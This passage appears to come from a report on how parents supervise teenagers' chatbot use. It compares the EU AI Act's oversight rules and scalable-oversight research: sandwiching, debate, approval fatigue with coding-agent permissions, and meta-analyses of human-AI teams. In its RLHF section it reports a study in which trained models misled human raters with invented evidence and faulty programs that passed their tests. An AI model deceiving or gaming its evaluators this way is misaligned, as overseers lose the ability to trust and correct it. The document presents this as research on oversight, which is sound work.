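Companies will probably raise the argument in future cases. In California and many other states, a court can reduce what a parent recovers for a child's death in proportion to the parent's share of the blame. If a jury awarded a father $10 million but held him 20% responsible, he would get $8 million. A company could argue that he ignored three invitations to link accounts. His lawyers could answer that most parents ignore such invitations, that the company knew this, and that linking might not have produced an alert anyway. Legislators could settle the question in advance by specifying that offering parental controls is no defense for an unsafe product.

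### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that grades exams or screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

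Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The organization must also monitor the system and inform the provider of any serious incident it sees.

These articles do not cover parents. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and Article 26 places duties on deployers, which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The two articles also do not apply yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed the starting date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as education and hiring. It moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

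The comparison is still useful, because it shows how much less a parent has to work with.

| | Overseer of a high-risk system in the EU | Parent with a linked ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The employer must ensure it | None required |
| Information | Enough to interpret the system's output | An alert naming the type of concern, without the chat |
| Protection against overtrust | The provider must help the overseer stay aware of the risk | No equivalent duty |
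| Power to intervene | Can override a decision or stop the system | Can limit hours and features, but the teenager can unlink |
| Support | The employer must provide it | Help pages and crisis lines |

Few people would want a law that requires parents to take a course before their child can use an AI for homework. Parents have authority because they are parents, and they know things about the child that no trained stranger could. Article 14 places its demands on the maker of the system, so much of it could apply to family tools without asking anything more of parents. A legislature could require a company to test its alerts on ordinary parents and show that most of them understand the message and know what to do next. None of the American measures described here is known to include such a test.

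## Experiments with non-experts supervising AI models

The EU's rules for high-risk systems assume a trained overseer with enough information to judge the system's output. AI safety researchers have studied the harder case of an overseer who knows less than the system. They call this problem scalable oversight, because supervision has to keep working as models become more capable than the people who check them. Their experiments measured how often untrained people reached the right answer, which studies of guardians have rarely done. The experiments did not ask parents to judge a child's chats.

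### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using existing models to study how non-experts could supervise AI. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. Cotra asked, for example, whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

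*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version tried at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could question a chatbot however they liked. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. An existing answer key replaced the experts.

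| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with a chatbot did better than either did alone, although the chatbot often made mistakes. Participants learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. They asked it for quotations they could look up in the story, or started a new chat for each possible answer to see whether it contradicted itself.

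Participants also became too sure of themselves. On the exam questions, the chatbot raised their accuracy by 18 percentage points and their average confidence by 26 points, from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, it was still wrong about one time in five. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they didn't know the subject well enough to object.

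The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without the chatbot. This exclusion suits the design but makes it harder to see cases in which the chatbot doesn't help. Researchers still use sandwiching. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies it to people who direct a coding model but can't judge the software it writes.

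### Judging a debate or a single adviser

A person who questions one chatbot may never learn what it left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. The method assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing it. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

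In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first used people as debaters, many of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single adviser. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

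In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, the judge never got the key evidence from the adviser. In a third of the mistakes they made in debates, the judge ended the debate before either side could answer the argument that convinced the judge.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so a single adviser rarely misled judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the models more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most convincing. Human judges then answered 88% of questions correctly with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy. AI judges made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive, but worse ones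 when a single adviser was more persuasive.

These stories were fictional, so judges had no opinion about the answer beforehand. Two later studies chose subjects on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

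In the table, "before" is the judges' accuracy with no help. The two later studies measured it separately for each method.

| Study and debaters | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | About 50% (guessing) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | About 50% (guessing) | 78% |
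| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 49% | 41% | 58% |

Judges were more accurate after a debate in all five rows, while a single adviser did not raise average accuracy in the two later studies. But Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which short debates did not make people better at answering hard questions about a text. The gains from debate are also smaller in the later studies, and 58% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages in the last row are consistent with groups of about 80 and 92 people. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, although the judges' improvement after a debate was statistically significant.

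The high scores in the first three rows also depended on quotations that judges could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Supervision may also be harder when models are stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, with debate having the highest success rate of the four.

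In Carro and colleagues' study, combining several people's judgments helped, but having them discuss the debate in a group added nothing. Votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% correct before the debate to 65% after it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that outside the laboratory, most people deciding whether to accept an AI model's answer have only that one adviser. The same applies to a parent reading a conversation report, who gets one account of the chat and has nobody there to challenge it.

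### Training on people's approval

Many chatbots learn partly from human ratings. People rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training may reward both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to check each answer about a long text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program. The researchers based the reward for programs on a couple of simple tests, which is roughly how the students checked them.

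After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, with a reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about a text, with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
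| Programs | 30% | 48% |

People put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for the texts and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. But the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, and their faulty programs passed the tests the students thought of.

The size of the effect is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious bugs in the training. The software had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered, and the model that scored the answers was never given the text. Because the chatbot had little chance of answering correctly, it could earn a reward mainly by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer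 model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They did not repeat the test with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some later evidence. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. That result concerns what the model wrote, not how many readers it fooled.

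Because of a bug, the scoring model in the original experiment had not seen the text. This makes the experiment a poor model of ordinary training but a rather good model of conversation reports, since a parent who rates a summary has not seen the chat. Suppose a company asked parents to rate their weekly reports and trained its software on the answers. Parents could reward a report for being clear, calm and well written, but they couldn't penalize it for leaving out a remark about self-harm. No company is known to train its reports this way. If one did, it would need raters who had read the whole conversation.

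### Approving an AI agent's actions

People also supervise AI in ordinary work. Claude Code is an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask for permission before most actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, which resembles alarm fatigue in hospital nurses.

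A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at stake. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in how the comparison turned out. Still, the testers' 13.6% is very low for commands the company had chosen to look dangerous.

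Users were much more critical of plans than of permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed for whole tasks. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because it was dangerous, but they were clearly reading the plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they describe something the user cares about in terms the user understands.

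### When people make a good system worse

Adding a person to an AI system can make results worse, even though the person can always accept the system's answer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

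The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

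Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one don't know when the AI is wrong either, so they overrule it at the wrong times.

The COVID-19 experiment can illustrate how this happens. Judges ended up correct in about 84% of the sessions in which the single adviser was right, and in about 37% of those in which it was wrong. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, they would have been correct about 79% of the time. That is much better than the 61% they managed alone, but worse than the 90% they would have got by always agreeing. However, people might trust an adviser more once they knew it was usually right.

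The newer evidence on generative AI is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the reason.

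This is consistent with the early sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. In that experiment, people and the chatbot were about equally good at the exam questions, and participants could check many of the chatbot's claims about the story. The effects in both meta-analyses also varied enormously, so an average can't predict how any particular combination of person and AI will perform.

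### How a guardian's position differs

| | Non-experts in the experiments | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The researchers know it | Often nobody knows it |
| Timing | Usually before anyone acts on the answer | Usually after the chat |
| What they see | A complete answer or argument, sometimes with verified quotations | What the company's software selects |
| Time | Minutes set aside for the task | Whatever a parent can spare |
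| Private knowledge | Usually little | Years of knowing the child |
| Power | Their verdict settles the answer, and may help train a model | Can act on the child's behalf, but can hardly change the model |

Participants in the sandwiching experiment saw the correct answer after every question and were still overconfident. This finding probably applies to guardians too, since they get less correction. For example, a mother who decides that an alert was a false alarm may never find out whether she was right.

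The gain in accuracy is less likely to carry over to a parent with a list of topics, who can't question the chatbot or check what it says. Participants gained more from doing those two things. Seeing the answers doesn't seem to have caused the gain, because participants improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Researchers could run a sandwiching experiment with parents by having clinicians judge the full conversations afterward. But the practitioners who assessed chatbots' replies to vulnerable young people sometimes disagreed with each other, so researchers could score parents only on cases where the experts agreed.

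The share of dangerous commands that people catch is a poor guide to how well alerts to parents work. A programmer who refuses a dangerous command prevents the damage, but a father who gets an alert about his son's chat can only respond to what has already happened.

It is more relevant to the requests that parents do get in advance, such as when a child asks to download an app or loosen a setting on Instagram. A parent who gets these requests several times a day may start to approve them out of habit. Children ask far less often than a coding agent does, so the drop to 5% is unlikely to apply to most families. The contrast with plans suggests that parents might pay more attention to a few important decisions, explained in ordinary language, than to a stream of small ones.

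A judge can't ask about evidence they don't suspect exists. Guardians face almost the same problem, because the company's system selects what they are shown. However, the rate at which advisers deceived judges doesn't apply to guardians. Those advisers were trying to win an argument for the wrong answer, whereas a conversation report usually omits things to protect the child's privacy or because the software missed them.

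Debate suggests getting a second account as a partial remedy. A company could have one model summarize why a chat looks harmless and another why it might be worrying, each with quotations that the software had verified. But this would expose more of the child's words, and a parent might find the conflicting reports confusing. The child can also give a second account and, unlike any model, explain what a message meant. Children may lie, but a parent who asks them at least no longer depends on one source.

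Carro and colleagues' result on voting would be harder to apply to parents. Each teenager on ChatGPT can link to only one adult, so two parents can't both receive an alert and judge it independently. Parents who have discussed their child with each other for years are also likely to make the same mistakes.

People who had three minutes to check an answer accepted many convincing mistakes, and a parent who skims a weekly report on a phone may do the same. Haste probably also makes parents more likely to fixate on one alarming remark, which they tend to do anyway. Most parents would stop what they were doing to deal with an alert about suicide, so the experiments with time limits apply better to routine reports than to emergencies.

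A guardian's main advantage is private knowledge of the child, which most of the experiments deliberately left out. Researchers chose fictional stories and obscure technologies so that judges would have little prior knowledge. A parent is more like the people who identified birds, at least on questions such as whether a daughter always talks this way before an exam. On such questions, the meta-analyses suggest that a parent and an AI system could do better together than either alone. Software may be better at judging whether a pattern across 3,000 messages is dangerous, and a parent who overrules it could make the result worse.

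That favors dividing the work. Software could search for remarks that recur over weeks and show them to the parent, who would judge what they mean for this child. The evidence for this idea comes from other tasks, and the 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

A confident report may also lead parents to doubt what they know privately. In 140 sessions of Rahman and colleagues' study, the judge was right at first and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. The judge ended up wrong in 71 of them. Parents presumably hold firmer views about their own child than about a COVID-19 claim. But a mother who correctly suspects that something is wrong could still be talked out of it by reading that her son had a positive week.

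**Guardians have little power over the model.** Scalable oversight is meant to correct the system. If people can judge a model's answers reliably, a company can train the model on their judgments, and every user benefits. A father who notices that ChatGPT has given his daughter bad advice about fasting can limit her hours or take away her phone, but the next girl who asks may get the same advice. Better judgment by guardians would make the chatbot safer only if the company collected their complaints and acted on them.

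A guardian can do things that no judge in these experiments could, such as sit with a frightened child or drive to a hospital. How accurate a guardian needs to be therefore depends on what they do with their judgment. In an experiment, a wrong verdict is simply a failure. But if a parent wrongly believes that a son may be suicidal, calmly asking him about it probably does little harm, while confiscating his phone may cut him off from the friend he would have confided in.
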